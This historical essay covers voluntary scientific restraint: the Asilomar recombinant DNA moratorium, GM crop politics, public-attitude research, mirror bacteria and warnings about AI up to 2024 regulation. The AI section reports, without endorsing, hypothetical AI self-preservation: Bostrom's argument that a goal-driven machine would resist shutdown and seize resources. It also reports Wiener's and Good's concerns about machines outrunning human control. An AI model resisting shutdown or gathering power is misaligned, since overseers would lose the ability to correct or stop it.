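While nuclear reactor builders were trying to work out how much danger the public would accept, a group of molecular biologists publicly warned of a danger in their own work that hardly anyone outside their field had heard of.

### The Berg letter and Asilomar

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus called SV40 into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. SV40 causes tumours in hamsters. Other biologists warned that the bacteria might escape and carry the virus's genes into people, and Berg put off the experiment. In 1973 Stanley Cohen of Stanford and Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco, found a fairly simple way to splice DNA from different species and have bacteria copy the result, called recombinant DNA. After that, a good graduate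 student could do the kind of experiment that Berg had postponed.

Some worried biologists wrote to the National Academy of Sciences in 1973, and the Academy asked Berg for help. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, Berg met seven colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in April 1974, and their open letter appeared in *Science* that July. *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1974) asked biologists everywhere to put off two types of experiment until somebody had assessed the hazards. One would have given bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would have joined DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself in bacteria. Other gene splicing could continue. Cohen and Boyer, who had invented the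 technique, both signed the letter.

The National Library of Medicine calls the 1974 moratorium on some gene-splicing experiments the first voluntary moratorium in the history of science. Leo Szilard's physicists had earlier agreed to withhold results but kept experimenting. The library also reports that everyone observed the 1974 moratorium, but nobody inspected the laboratories, so we can say only that no breach came to light.

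In February 1975 about 150 people met at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast, to decide how the work could resume. Nearly all were scientists, with a few lawyers and a group of journalists who had agreed to publish nothing until the meeting ended. The organisers limited the discussion to laboratory safety, leaving out biological weapons and the alteration of human genes. Leaving out weapons made agreement easier, but it was a serious omission because the Soviet government, whose scientists attended, was secretly starting a programme to use the new genetics in weapons.

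Many of those present disliked the idea of rules. The lawyers seem to have changed some minds by explaining that universities might have to pay damages if laboratory workers fell ill. On the last day, a large majority voted to match the precautions to the estimated risk of each experiment. Biologists would use sealed cabinets and filtered air for the riskier work, and bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. They would still not splice genes from the most dangerous microbes.

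Nobody had yet made such a weakened bacterium. Roy Curtiss, a microbiologist in Alabama, spent more than a year breeding a strain of *E. coli* that needed chemicals absent from the human gut. In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for most American biomedical research, turned the Asilomar principles into detailed guidelines. The guidelines set four levels of laboratory security, from ordinary good practice to airlocks and showers.

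The NIH began to loosen the guidelines within three years, mainly because the feared accidents had not happened. By the early 1980s most gene-splicing experiments needed no advance approval. NIH scientists had also tested something close to Berg's original worry by putting DNA from a mouse virus into *E. coli* and feeding the bacteria to mice, which did not catch the virus. David Collingridge thought people should handle a young technology in roughly this way, with precautions they could easily relax if the danger turned out to be small.

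Several of the scientists came to regret their involvement. James Watson, a co-discoverer of the structure of DNA who had signed the letter, soon called it a mistake. Berg was less sure. In March 1977, after he had seen how the public reacted, he told a television interviewer that "in that time and place it was the right thing to do", but that he did not know what he would say if he had to do it again, according to Distillations, a history of science magazine.

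### The Cambridge hearings

In 1976 Harvard University planned to convert some rooms into a laboratory for moderately risky gene splicing. Members of its biology faculty objected, and the news reached Alfred Vellucci, the mayor of Cambridge, Massachusetts. Cambridge Day, a local newspaper, writes that Vellucci loathed Harvard. He called a public hearing for 23 June, the day the NIH released its guidelines.

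MIT's *Hypothetical Risk* (1976), a film of the hearings, shows Vellucci telling the scientists to "refrain from using the alphabet", because most people in the room did not know what their abbreviations meant. He said that something might crawl out of the laboratory, "such as a Frankenstein". GBH's *Fifty years later, Cambridge hearings on gene editing inspire theater production* (2026) quotes him telling the meeting that some people took his talk of Frankenstein as a joke, but that he meant it as a description of the results of combining genes in new ways. This hearing and another on 7 July both drew more people than the room could hold, according to *Current Opinion* (1976), an article by Science for the People, a group of scientists critical of the research.

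The council halted the riskier experiments for three months, later extended the halt, and asked the city manager, James Sullivan, to set up a review board. In a letter to the council, Sullivan mentioned advice to fill the board with supporters and opponents of the research (Sullivan, 1976). He instead appointed local residents, including a doctor, a public health nurse and a former city councillor. They heard 75 hours of testimony from at least 35 people and deliberated for 25 hours. According to The Harvard Crimson's *Testing ‘God’s Law’*, they decided unanimously in January 1977 that the research could go ahead under rules slightly stricter than those of the NIH. The extra rules included safety training for laboratory workers and a seat for technicians on the committees that oversaw the work. Vellucci still wanted a ban, but when he could not get one he voted for the ordinance, and the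 council passed it unanimously. Berkeley and San Diego also tried to regulate their universities, according to the National Library of Medicine.

The residents may have calmed down because the 75 hours of testimony helped them understand the science, because they had the power to say no, or because scientists had to come and answer their questions. One board in one university town is too little evidence to tell which. The rules did not drive the industry away. Biogen, one of the first gene-splicing companies, opened a laboratory in Cambridge in 1982, and the city later became a world centre of biotechnology.

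### Why the restraint held

The biologists kept to their halt for seven months and then accepted rules, whereas the physicists of 1939 could not keep fission quiet for three. This was partly because Berg and his colleagues asked for much less. They wanted others to postpone a few types of experiment, while the physicists had been asked to give up credit for discoveries they had already made. Few laboratories could do the experiments, and the people who ran the leading ones had signed the letter. In the United States most of these laboratories depended on the NIH, which could withdraw a grant from anyone who broke its rules. In Britain the Medical Research Council, another public funder, told its laboratories to postpone the experiments.

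There was also little money at stake yet. According to the abstract of the *Summary statement of the Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA molecules* (1975), the new techniques still had no practical applications. But Stanford had already applied for a patent on Cohen and Boyer's method in November 1974, during the halt. Boyer co-founded Genentech in April 1976, and its shares more than doubled within an hour when they first went on sale in 1980. The NIH could not make companies follow its guidelines if they took none of its money, although most of those companies said they would. In 1977 Congress considered several bills that would have bound everyone, but scientists, including some who had supported the halt, lobbied successfully against them.

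If the letter had come in 1980 instead of 1974, it would also have asked Genentech's shareholders to wait, and I doubt they would have agreed so readily.

### Modified crops in America and Europe

Companies had invested heavily in modified crops before most shoppers had heard of them. In 1992 the US Food and Drug Administration decided to treat foods from modified plants much like any others, so companies could usually sell them after a voluntary consultation. Calgene, a Californian company, began selling a tomato modified to soften slowly in 1994. Two years later American farmers began planting soybeans that Monsanto, a chemical company, had modified to survive its own weedkiller.

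British shoppers were willing to buy modified food at first. In 1996 two supermarket chains introduced a purée made from modified tomatoes. It was clearly labelled and cheaper than the ordinary kind, and it sold well. Monsanto's modified soybeans, by contrast, saved farmers trouble but offered shoppers no benefit they would notice. American traders mixed them with ordinary beans, so Europeans could not easily avoid them. As Chauncey Starr had suggested in 1969, people object more to a danger they have not chosen.

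Modified crops also reached British shoppers at a terrible time. In March 1996, after years of assuring the public that beef was safe, the British government admitted that people had probably caught a fatal brain disease from cattle with "mad cow disease". The admission gave shoppers good reason to distrust officials who called a food safe, though the disease had nothing to do with modified crops. Monsanto ran an advertising campaign in Britain in 1998 to explain the benefits of its crops, but opposition grew. The next year the company's head, Robert Shapiro, told a Greenpeace conference that Monsanto had probably antagonised more people than it had persuaded. By then British supermarkets were removing modified ingredients from their own brands, and they stopped selling the tomato purée too.

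The European Union approved no new modified crops between 1998 and 2004. It later required labels and let member countries ban cultivation, which more than half of them did. Spain grows most of Europe's small modified crop. European supermarkets sell little modified food, but Europe still imports large quantities of modified soybeans for animal feed. In the United States, more than 90 per cent of the maize, soybeans and cotton grown is now modified.

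Technological momentum helps to explain why America and Europe came to treat modified crops so differently. By 1999 about half of America's soybeans were modified, and farmers, seed companies and exporters would all have lost money if the country had moved away from them. European farmers had barely started growing modified crops, and European supermarkets could drop modified ingredients at little cost. The seed companies controlled the use of their seeds through patents and contracts, but they could not control whether people would eat the food made from them.

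The fear that modified crops would harm people's health was probably misplaced. In 2016 the US National Academies reviewed hundreds of studies and found no evidence that foods from these crops were riskier than other foods. Some opponents had different objections, such as heavier use of weedkillers or the power of a few seed companies, which studies of food safety do not cover.

### Testing the deficit model

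Many scientists concluded that the public needed educating. The idea that people fear a technology because they know too little about it is called the deficit model. Scientists and the public certainly disagree. In a Pew poll, 88 per cent of scientists thought genetically modified foods were safe to eat, compared with 37 per cent of the American public.

Allum, Sturgis and colleagues (2008) ran the broadest test of the model in *Science knowledge and attitudes across cultures*. They collected 193 national surveys from 40 countries, dated 1989 to 2004, that included both a science quiz and questions about attitudes. A typical quiz item asked whether ordinary tomatoes contain genes. For each survey, they estimated how much more favourable the attitudes of people with higher quiz scores were, after allowing for age, sex and education, and then combined the 499 estimates.

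The average effect was 0.08, which means that someone who scores one standard deviation above average, and so knows more than about 84 per cent of people, will be more favourable than about 53 per cent of them. The effect was larger, 0.14, for attitudes to science in general. For modified food it was about zero, except when the quiz was about biology, where adding up the terms of the model gives about 0.07. People who know more science are slightly keener on it, but the difference is far too small to explain the gap in the Pew poll.

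Sturgis, Brunton-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Testing the cultural-invariance hypothesis*, found the same positive link between knowledge of science and attitudes to it in all but one of 144 countries. But neither study shows that teaching people about science makes them more favourable to it, because people who already like science may pay more attention to it.

Nanotechnology, the making of materials and devices on the scale of atoms and molecules, offered a chance to distinguish between the two explanations. In 2006 more than 80 per cent of Americans had heard little or nothing about it. Of those who had heard more, 81 per cent thought its benefits outweighed its risks, compared with 47 per cent of everyone else. An optimist could infer that more of the public would favour the technology as they learned about it.

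Kahan, Braman and colleagues tested this with 1,862 Americans in *The Future of Nanotechnology Risk Perceptions* (2008), a shorter version of which appeared in 2009 as *Cultural cognition of the risks and benefits of nanotechnology*. About 1,500 people read only a two-sentence definition of nanotechnology. About 350 others also read one paragraph on possible benefits, such as better treatments for disease, and one on possible risks, such as harm from breathing in tiny particles. Everyone then rated nanotechnology on a scale from 1 (risks much greater than benefits) to 4 (benefits much greater than risks).

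Kahan and colleagues also sorted people by their values, using a scheme based on Mary Douglas's work. The scheme contrasts her egalitarians with hierarchs, who accept differences in rank, and her individualists with communitarians, who put the group first.

| Average rating, from 1 to 4 | Definition only | Definition and two paragraphs |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 2.66 | 2.65 |
| Hierarchical individualists | 2.65 | 2.81 |
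| Egalitarian individualists | 2.56 | 2.60 |
| Hierarchical communitarians | 2.63 | 2.47 |
| Egalitarian communitarians | 2.73 | 2.57 |

The paragraphs did not change the average opinion, because they moved people in opposite directions. Hierarchical individualists became more favourable, and both communitarian groups less so. People who already knew about nanotechnology were also unusually relaxed about mad cow disease and private gun ownership, which their knowledge of nanotechnology could not explain. Kahan and colleagues concluded that a third factor, probably individualism, had made these people both curious about the technology and comfortable with it.

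This is good evidence against the optimist but weaker evidence that a culture war is coming. The largest shifts were 0.16 on a scale from 1 to 4, and every group stayed near the middle. The groups averaged fewer than 90 readers, so the figure for each is rough. *Contested science*, a 2021 experiment, found that only about 9 per cent of participants became more extreme in their views when they read evidence about nanotechnology. Nearly all of those who did had already believed strongly in its benefits.

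People's opinions of a new technology may depend more on who argues for or against it than on the arguments. In *Biased Assimilation, Polarization, and Cultural Credibility* (Braman, Kahan and colleagues, 2008), a follow-up by much the same team, people heard arguments from advocates who seemed to hold particular values. Listeners' usual opinions reversed when advocates took the side opposite to the one their values would suggest, and the division among listeners disappeared when advocates' values had no consistent relation to their positions. Nanotechnology never acquired well-known supporters and opponents identified with particular values, which may be why it never became as controversial as nuclear power.

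Fernbach, Light and colleagues (2019), in *Extreme opponents of genetically modified foods know the least*, asked 501 American adults how strongly they opposed modified food, how well they thought they understood it, and whether each of 15 scientific statements was true. With each step up the seven-point scale of opposition, the average quiz score, which could range from −45 to 45, fell by 1.35 points, and people's rating of their own understanding rose by 0.26 points. The strongest opponents scored about 8 points lower than people with no opposition, but rated their understanding about 1.5 points higher out of seven.

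The overconfidence appeared again in samples of about 500 people each in the United States, France and Germany. The drop in knowledge was clear only in the United States, although Fernbach and colleagues found it in 20 of 25 countries in an older, larger European survey. They also found the same pattern for gene therapy but not for climate change, where people's politics predicted their views much better.

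In *Are GM food opponents stupid?* (2019), Claire Robinson of GMWatch, a group that campaigns against modified crops, complained that the paper seemed to confirm the industry's low opinion of its critics, and questioned whether the evidence was sound. A fair objection is that a quiz on electrons and DNA does not measure what somebody knows about farming or seed patents. However, 73 per cent of respondents in one of the studies gave food safety or health as their main reason for concern, and knowledge of genetics is relevant to both.

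Overconfidence is probably not limited to opponents. In Fernbach's American data, the people least opposed to modified food also rated their own understanding fairly highly. Fonseca, Pettitt and colleagues (2023), in *People with more extreme attitudes towards science have self-confidence in their understanding*, likewise link confidence to extreme attitudes in general. If that is right, a leaflet is unlikely to do much for the people scientists most want to reach, because they think they already understand the subject.

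### Mirror bacteria

Fifty years after Berg's letter, biologists tried to stop the development of mirror bacteria, which did not yet exist. Many molecules in living things come in left-handed and right-handed forms, like a pair of gloves. All known life builds its proteins from left-handed parts and its DNA from right-handed ones, and a mirror bacterium would do the reverse.

On 12 December 2024, 38 scientists, including two Nobel laureates, called on others not to create mirror bacteria, which would be built from mirror images of the molecules in natural bacteria. Noema's *The Doomsday Organism* describes the 299-page technical report they published in support. Immune systems recognise microbes largely by the shapes of their molecules, so they might not notice a mirror bacterium until it was too late. The viruses and other microbes that normally keep bacteria in check would probably be unable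 to attack it. It might spread through soil and water, infecting people, animals and plants.

The strongest reason to doubt the danger is that a mirror bacterium might starve, since most of its potential food would have the wrong handedness. The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* answers that some nutrients have no handedness, and that with few predators even a poorly fed population could grow. Nobody can settle this by experiment without building the organism, whereas Berg's critics could feed bacteria to mice and see what happened.

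Some of the 38 had worked towards mirror life before deciding against it, and they do not believe that anyone is now pursuing mirror bacteria. Scientists met in Paris and Manchester in 2025 to discuss the risks. A UNESCO ethics committee recommended a worldwide moratorium on creating mirror cells. ECOticias, an environmental news site, reports that the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation and another funder have refused to pay for such work. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, proposed an international code of conduct and voluntary pledges, followed by government regulation of the key enabling technologies.

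Like the pause of 1974, the pause on mirror bacteria has the support of people who could have done the work, and there is no product to lose. A mirror bacterium is probably at least ten years away, so researchers give up little by agreeing not to build one. Agreement is harder to reach on the earlier steps. As Ireland (2026) explains in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*, mirror-image molecules could make useful medicines because the body breaks them down slowly. To make them in quantity, chemists would like a mirror version of the ribosome, the part of a cell that assembles proteins. A mirror ribosome would not be alive and could not spread, but it is one of the hardest parts of a mirror bacterium to build, so making one would bring the bacterium closer.

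## Warnings about thinking machines, 1950–2025

Thinking machines did not exist when Alan Turing discussed them on British radio in May 1951. Turing, a mathematician who had helped to design some of the first computers, said that if a machine could think, it might think better than people do, "and then where should we be?" He added, in a passage quoted in Wilks's *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* (2019), that people would feel greatly humbled even if they kept control by turning off the power at strategic moments. Muehlhauser's *AI Risk & Opportunity* (2012) lists another talk from that year in which Turing expected machines to take control at some stage. On the radio he said this might take up to a thousand years, and few listeners seem to have been alarmed.

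### Wiener and Good

Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at MIT, wanted people to worry about automation sooner. He had worked on aiming anti-aircraft guns during the Second World War and later founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. He decided to turn from secrecy to "the greatest publicity" (IEEE Technology and Society Magazine, 2017). An essay he wrote on the machine age in 1949 never appeared, according to the journalist John Markoff, but his book *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950) reached ordinary readers. In it he called the automatic machine the equivalent of slave labour and predicted unemployment that would make the Depression of the 1930s look like "a pleasant joke" (The American Interest, *Lessons from the First Automation Crisis*, 2020).

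A decade later, Wiener (1960) turned from machines' effect on jobs to whether people could control them. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, he attacked the popular belief that nothing can come out of a machine except what its makers put in. His example was a checkers (draughts) program developed at IBM. It kept a record of its games and adjusted the weight it gave to features such as the number of pieces and their freedom to move. After 10 to 20 hours of play, it could beat its programmer, who had written every rule but couldn't foresee its moves.

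Wiener argued that because machines work so much faster than people, their makers may understand what a machine is doing only after it has finished. Turning off the power, as Turing suggested, helps only if somebody knows when to do it. Wiener compared the makers to patients with ataxia, whose muscles work but who fall over because they can't feel where their legs are. If people can't step in quickly enough, the outcome depends on the instructions they gave at the start. They had better be sure, he wrote, that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". The owner of an automatic bottle factory who asks for maximum output could go bankrupt making bottles he can't sell. A general who trains a machine on a war game might win by the game's scoring rules even as his country is destroyed.

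Arthur Samuel, the IBM engineer who had written the best-known checkers program, replied in the same journal that September. He wrote that a machine has no will and that its conclusions follow from what people have put into it. Samuel was right that his program had no will, but Wiener's argument doesn't depend on a machine having one. It requires only a fast machine and a careless instruction, as in the bottle factory example. The argument was less convincing as an immediate warning, because in 1960 people could still keep such machines to tasks where mistakes did little harm, such as checkers.

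Irving John Good was a statistician who had broken German codes with Turing at Bletchley Park during the war. According to the blog post *Good 1964*, he gave talks in 1962 and 1963 on what would happen after machines overtook people, and published them as a long paper. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still, leading to an "intelligence explosion". Good argued that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people would ever need to make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

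Whether an intelligence explosion follows depends on how quickly the design work gets harder. If the first machine takes two years to design its successor, and each successor works twice as fast as the one before, the generations take 2, 1, ½, ¼ years and so on, and the total never exceeds four years. But if each design is also twice as difficult as the last, every generation takes two years and progress is steady. Good's argument does not show which case is closer to the truth. *Machine Learning Futures 6* (2016) points out that engineers long ago made tools that could make more precise tools, and that this only led to better lathes. The comparison is partly fair, but engineers still had to design each new lathe.

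Good opened his paper with the claim that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. He was not trying to frighten anyone, but he later changed his mind about such machines. The writer James Barrat found a note from 1998 in which Good suspected that "survival" should have been "extinction". The paper appeared in a specialist volume that few people outside computing would have read. Good had more influence on the public as an adviser to Stanley Kubrick on *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), in which a spaceship's computer kills most of the crew.

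### The automation scare of the 1960s

Americans who worried about computers in the early 1960s mostly feared for their jobs. Unemployment rose from 5.0 per cent in June 1959 to 7.1 per cent in May 1961. *Automation and Job Loss* (2014) quotes a February 1961 *Time* article, "The Automation Jobless", in which a business expert called automation the country's second most important problem, after peace. In 1963 *Life* photographed a machine tool called the Milwaukee-Matic surrounded by the 18 workers it could replace, according to The Wilson Quarterly's *Automation Anxiety*. The country had 180 such machines. The historian Andrew McGee, in *Confronting Automation*, describes an "automation panic" in the press and among the public.

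On 9 March 1964, President Johnson asked Congress to create a commission on automation, and mentioned "the spectre of poverty in the midst of plenty" in his *Letter to the President of the Senate and to the Speaker* (Johnson, 1964). Thirteen days later he received a more alarming letter from the Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution (1964), a group of activists, academics and writers who thought a commission would fall far short. Its members included Linus Pauling, who had campaigned against nuclear fallout, and James Boggs, a car worker. Twenty-six people signed the original letter, and the list later grew to 35.

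The committee's name referred to revolutions in weapons, human rights and "cybernation", its word for the combination of computers with self-regulating machines. Its members argued that these machines could produce almost unlimited goods with less and less human labour. But most people need wages to buy goods. As machines took their jobs, they would no longer be able to buy what the machines made, and factories would stand idle while people were in need. Output per hour of work had grown by more than 3.5 per cent a year since 1960, which was unusually fast, and the committee expected this growth to accelerate. It also expected private companies to create few new jobs in the coming years. It put true unemployment at 8 million, twice the official figure, because many people had given up looking for work.

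The committee wanted the government to encourage cybernation and to give every family an adequate income as a right, whether or not anyone in the family had a job. It also suggested using the government's licensing powers to regulate the speed and direction of the change. A White House lawyer replied that officials would give the ideas "thoughtful consideration".

Congress approved the National Commission on Technology, Automation, and Economic Progress that August. Its members included Walter Reuther, head of the car workers' union, and Thomas Watson of IBM, who took no part in recommendations about computers because his company sold them. The commission published its findings in *Technology and the American Economy* (1966). It responded to the idea that machines were about to make paid work obsolete by writing, "We dissent from this view."

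The commission started from the growth needed to keep unemployment steady. If output per hour rises by 3 per cent in a year, the number of people who want work rises by 1.5 per cent, and average hours fall by 0.5 per cent, output has to grow by 4 per cent (3 + 1.5 − 0.5). Between 1953 and 1960 American output grew by only 2.4 per cent a year. The commission calculated that another 0.4 points a year would have stopped unemployment from rising. Machines had put some workers out of their jobs, but the general shortage of jobs came from too little spending.

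If machines had made workers unnecessary, a tax cut should have done little for the unemployed, whereas if spending was too low, it should have helped a great deal. Congress cut taxes in 1964, and unemployment fell from 5.4 per cent to about 4 per cent by the time the commission reported, while companies went on installing machines. This is strong evidence for the commission's explanation, though the war in Vietnam was also starting to create jobs. Unskilled workers and black workers, whom the committee had expected to suffer most from cybernation, gained more than proportionately.

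The commission also published a projection for 1975, which readers can check against the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment status of the civilian noninstitutional population, 1944 to date*.

| | Commission's projection | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Employment, 1964 to 1975 | up 26% | up 24% |
| Farm employment, 1964 to 1975 | down about 1 million | down 1.1 million |
| Unemployment rate in 1975 | 3% (assumed) | 8.5% |

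The employment projection in the first row looks more accurate than it was because two errors offset each other. The commission's figures imply that the number of people working or looking for work would grow by about 23 per cent, but it grew by 28 per cent, partly because far more women took jobs. Employment would have risen well above the projection if a severe recession had not pulled it down. The commission was much too confident that governments had learned how to prevent such recessions, and wrote that any future creep in unemployment would be the fault of public policy.

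Its critics on the committee made less accurate predictions. Private employers added more than ten million jobs between 1964 and 1975, and from the early 1970s output per hour grew more slowly rather than faster. In *Why Are There Still So Many Jobs?*, Autor (2015) explains that machines replace workers in some tasks but make them more productive in others, and that the extra output raises demand for labour. Some machines also failed to spread. In 1961, General Motors began using an early industrial robot, the Unimate, to handle red-hot door handles in New Jersey. Other manufacturers were reluctant to pay for an unproven machine while labour was plentiful, and American robot-making declined.

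The public stopped worrying about automation before it did most of its damage. The New York Review of Books noted that the economy was booming when Congress set up the commission, and by 1969 unemployment was down to 3.5 per cent. The American Interest argues that automation began to hurt factory workers badly only after the recession of 1973–74, when politicians found it easier to blame Japan. Foreign competition and expensive oil did destroy some of those jobs, so it is hard to say how much harm automation caused. But public fear followed the unemployment rate more closely than it followed the spread of automation. Congress never created the income floor that both the committee and the commission had wanted.

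### Weizenbaum, Joy and Bostrom

Joseph Weizenbaum's worry began with his own program, ELIZA, which he published in 1966 while working at MIT. It imitated a psychotherapist by looking for keywords in what the user typed, swapping "my" for "your" and returning the sentence as a question. Weizenbaum was disturbed to find his secretary treating her exchanges with it as private, although she knew that the program understood nothing. Some of his colleagues foresaw cheap automated therapy.

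Weizenbaum's objection was moral and did not depend on machines getting cleverer. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), he wrote that since nobody knew how to make computers wise, "we ought not now to give computers tasks that demand wisdom" (quoted in The New Republic's *Does It Hold Up?*). *The Limits of Computation* explains that he also thought computers had strengthened people's older tendency to see themselves as machines.

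Weizenbaum's book annoyed his fellow researchers. In a published exchange with Weizenbaum and McCarthy, Benjamin Kuipers complained that its "sometimes shrill" accusations against AI researchers distracted readers from its more valuable points. The biologist Joshua Lederberg sent a review to the *New York Times* and a copy to McCarthy (Lederberg, 1976). The book lasted longest in Germany, which Weizenbaum had fled as a boy. The German edition reached its fifteenth printing in 2020 (Sarasin, 2022).

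In April 2000 Bill Joy, the chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, published an essay in *Wired* called "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us". Joy feared machines that could copy themselves. A nuclear bomb explodes once and takes a rich government to build, but a small group might one day release an engineered microbe, a tiny robot or an intelligent machine that multiplied on its own. He proposed that scientists give up some lines of research. Newspapers around the world covered the essay, mainly because of who wrote it. The US government, which had just announced a large programme of nanotechnology research, went ahead with it. Joy had no laboratory to close and no agreement to offer, and unlike Paul Berg in 1974, he was asking for a permanent halt to whole fields.

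*Superintelligence* (2014), by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, brought Good's argument to a wide audience. Bostrom argued that a machine with almost any goal would have reasons to resist being switched off and to gather resources, since both would help it reach the goal. A sufficiently capable machine told to make paper clips might therefore take over the world to make more of them. The example resembles Wiener's bottle factory, except that the machine is cleverer and the owner can no longer halt production on discovering the mistake. Critics doubted that a machine could be clever enough to outwit humanity and still follow such a foolish instruction. Bostrom replied that cleverness is skill at reaching goals and does not by itself give a machine better ones.

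Bostrom's *Superintelligence* was a bestseller, and the *New Yorker* profiled him at length in "The Doomsday Invention" (Khatchadourian, 2015). Elon Musk recommended the book and in 2015 donated $10 million to research on keeping AI safe. Sam Altman wrote that year that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. In December, he, Musk and others founded OpenAI, partly because they feared what a single company might do with such a machine. Szilard had pressed for an American atomic bomb for much the same reason. Good's first view, that people should build the machine early to be safe, proved effective in recruiting engineers.

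### ChatGPT and the letters of 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT, a program that answers typed requests in fluent prose, on 30 November 2022. The company called it a "research preview" and did not expect much of it. A million people signed up within five days, and by one widely quoted estimate 100 million were using it two months later. Microsoft and Google hurried to release their own chatbots. People who had known thinking machines mostly from films and books could now try one on their phones and judge its abilities for themselves.

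On 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released its GPT-4 model, the Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter. In it, the institute asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose the pause if the laboratories refused. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including Elon Musk and Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited computer scientists in the world.

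The pause did not happen. People who could do the work had supported Berg's letter, but the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, the companies building the strongest models, did not sign this one. Musk had incorporated a new AI company two weeks before the letter came out. The organisers wanted a pause that outsiders could verify, but there was no agreed way to check what a company was training, and no funder like the NIH to punish companies that cheated. Six months was also a long time for a company to pause on the promise that its rivals would do the same.

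On 1 May 2023 the *New York Times* reported that Geoffrey Hinton had left Google. Hinton, then 75, had spent decades developing neural networks, the technique behind nearly all modern AI. He left so that he could discuss its dangers without having to consider the effect on Google. He had once thought that machines cleverer than people were 30 to 50 years away, but no longer did. He told the newspaper that part of him regretted his life's work, and that he consoled himself with the normal excuse: "If I hadn't done it, somebody else would have." He was probably right. Unlike Joseph Rotblat when he left Los Alamos, Hinton could explain his reasons publicly, but by then others could develop the technology without him.

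Four weeks later the Center for AI Safety, a research charity in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton and Bengio signed it, and this time so did Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. The statement did not commit them to any particular action, so some people who wanted to halt AI and some who wanted to build it first both signed.

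### Advertisement, distraction or warning

Many researchers thought the letters did harm. Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender, who had criticised large language models in a well-known 2021 paper, replied to the pause letter within days, with two of their co-authors. They wanted attention for people AI was already hurting. Companies had taken writers' and artists' work without permission. OpenAI's contractor in Kenya had paid workers less than $2 an hour to read and label descriptions of violence and sexual abuse. Police in Detroit had arrested an innocent man, Robert Williams, in 2020 because a face-recognition program had picked out his photograph. In their view, talk of a future superintelligence let companies present themselves as guardians of humanity while leaving other people to deal with the existing damage.

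Other critics thought the warnings were good for business, because a product that might end the world must be very powerful, and investors like powerful products. Altman had also suggested to the Senate on 16 May 2023 that the government should license the most capable models. Licensing could favour large companies, because a new competitor may not be able to afford the lawyers that a licence requires. Yann LeCun, then the chief AI scientist at Meta, accused the heads of rival companies of spreading fear to get rules that would shut out free, openly available models. Meta was giving its own models away, so LeCun also had an interest in preventing such rules.

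The warners answered that people had feared thinking machines before anyone sold them. Turing and Wiener had nothing to sell, and Hinton had given up a well-paid job. This is a good defense of Hinton and Bengio, but not of Altman, who had a product to sell. Edison also had a commercial motive when he correctly told New Yorkers that alternating current could kill them, so such a motive is a reason to check a claim but not to reject it.

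The companies' response to proposed regulation is better evidence of their motives. In 2024 OpenAI and Google opposed a Californian bill that would have made developers guard against catastrophes, although OpenAI's Altman and Google's Hassabis had signed the statement on extinction. Anthropic asked for the bill to be weakened and later said that its benefits probably outweighed its costs. If the companies had wanted heavy rules to keep out competitors, OpenAI should have welcomed this bill, which applied only to very expensive models. Its opposition counts against this theory of regulatory capture. It fits the simpler complaint that the companies preferred general warnings about AI to rules they would have to follow.

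People who warned of AI catastrophe were accused of distracting from present harms, and they replied that both concerns often call for the same measures. Outside testing, for example, can reveal that a model discriminates against job applicants or that it explains how to make a weapon. Survey experiments later found that reading about catastrophe did not make people care less about present harms. However, the experiments did not test whether the warnings take up legislators' limited time. Before Britain's AI summit in November 2023, over 100 trade unions, campaign groups and individuals protested that the agenda had squeezed out workers and the communities most affected by AI.

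### Rules made and unmade

On 30 October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order that covered both kinds of concern. It directed federal agencies to address discrimination, privacy and the effects of AI on workers. It also required companies to tell the government when they trained a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations, and to share the results of their safety tests. No known model had yet passed that threshold. Counting calculations is a crude way to identify a dangerous model, but it was a practical response to the Collingridge dilemma, because a company knows the number before training starts, when nobody yet knows what the model will be able to do.

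The British summit opened two days later at Bletchley Park, where Turing and Good had worked. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". They agreed to keep meeting but set no binding rules. Britain and the United States each announced an institute to test new models.

The European Union passed a binding law, the AI Act. The European Commission's proposal of April 2021, made before ChatGPT was released, sorted AI systems by use. For example, it would ban ranking citizens by their behaviour and require strict checks on software for choosing job applicants. Chatbots fitted badly into this scheme because the same chatbot can write poems or screen job applicants. The European Parliament wanted separate duties for the makers of such general-purpose models, while France, Germany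 and Italy, two of which had promising AI companies, resisted. The compromise of December 2023 required makers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations to test them for serious risks and report accidents. The law came into force in August 2024, and the duties on general-purpose models began a year later. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing many of the rules on high-risk uses until December 2027.

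California, where most of the leading American AI companies are based, tried to go further than the federal government. Its bill SB 1047 covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write a safety plan and be able to shut a model down, and the state could have sued them if they failed to take reasonable care and a disaster followed. Hinton, Bengio and Musk supported the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He argued that it singled out large models even if people used them for harmless tasks, and that it could give a false sense of security about smaller models that might be just as dangerous.

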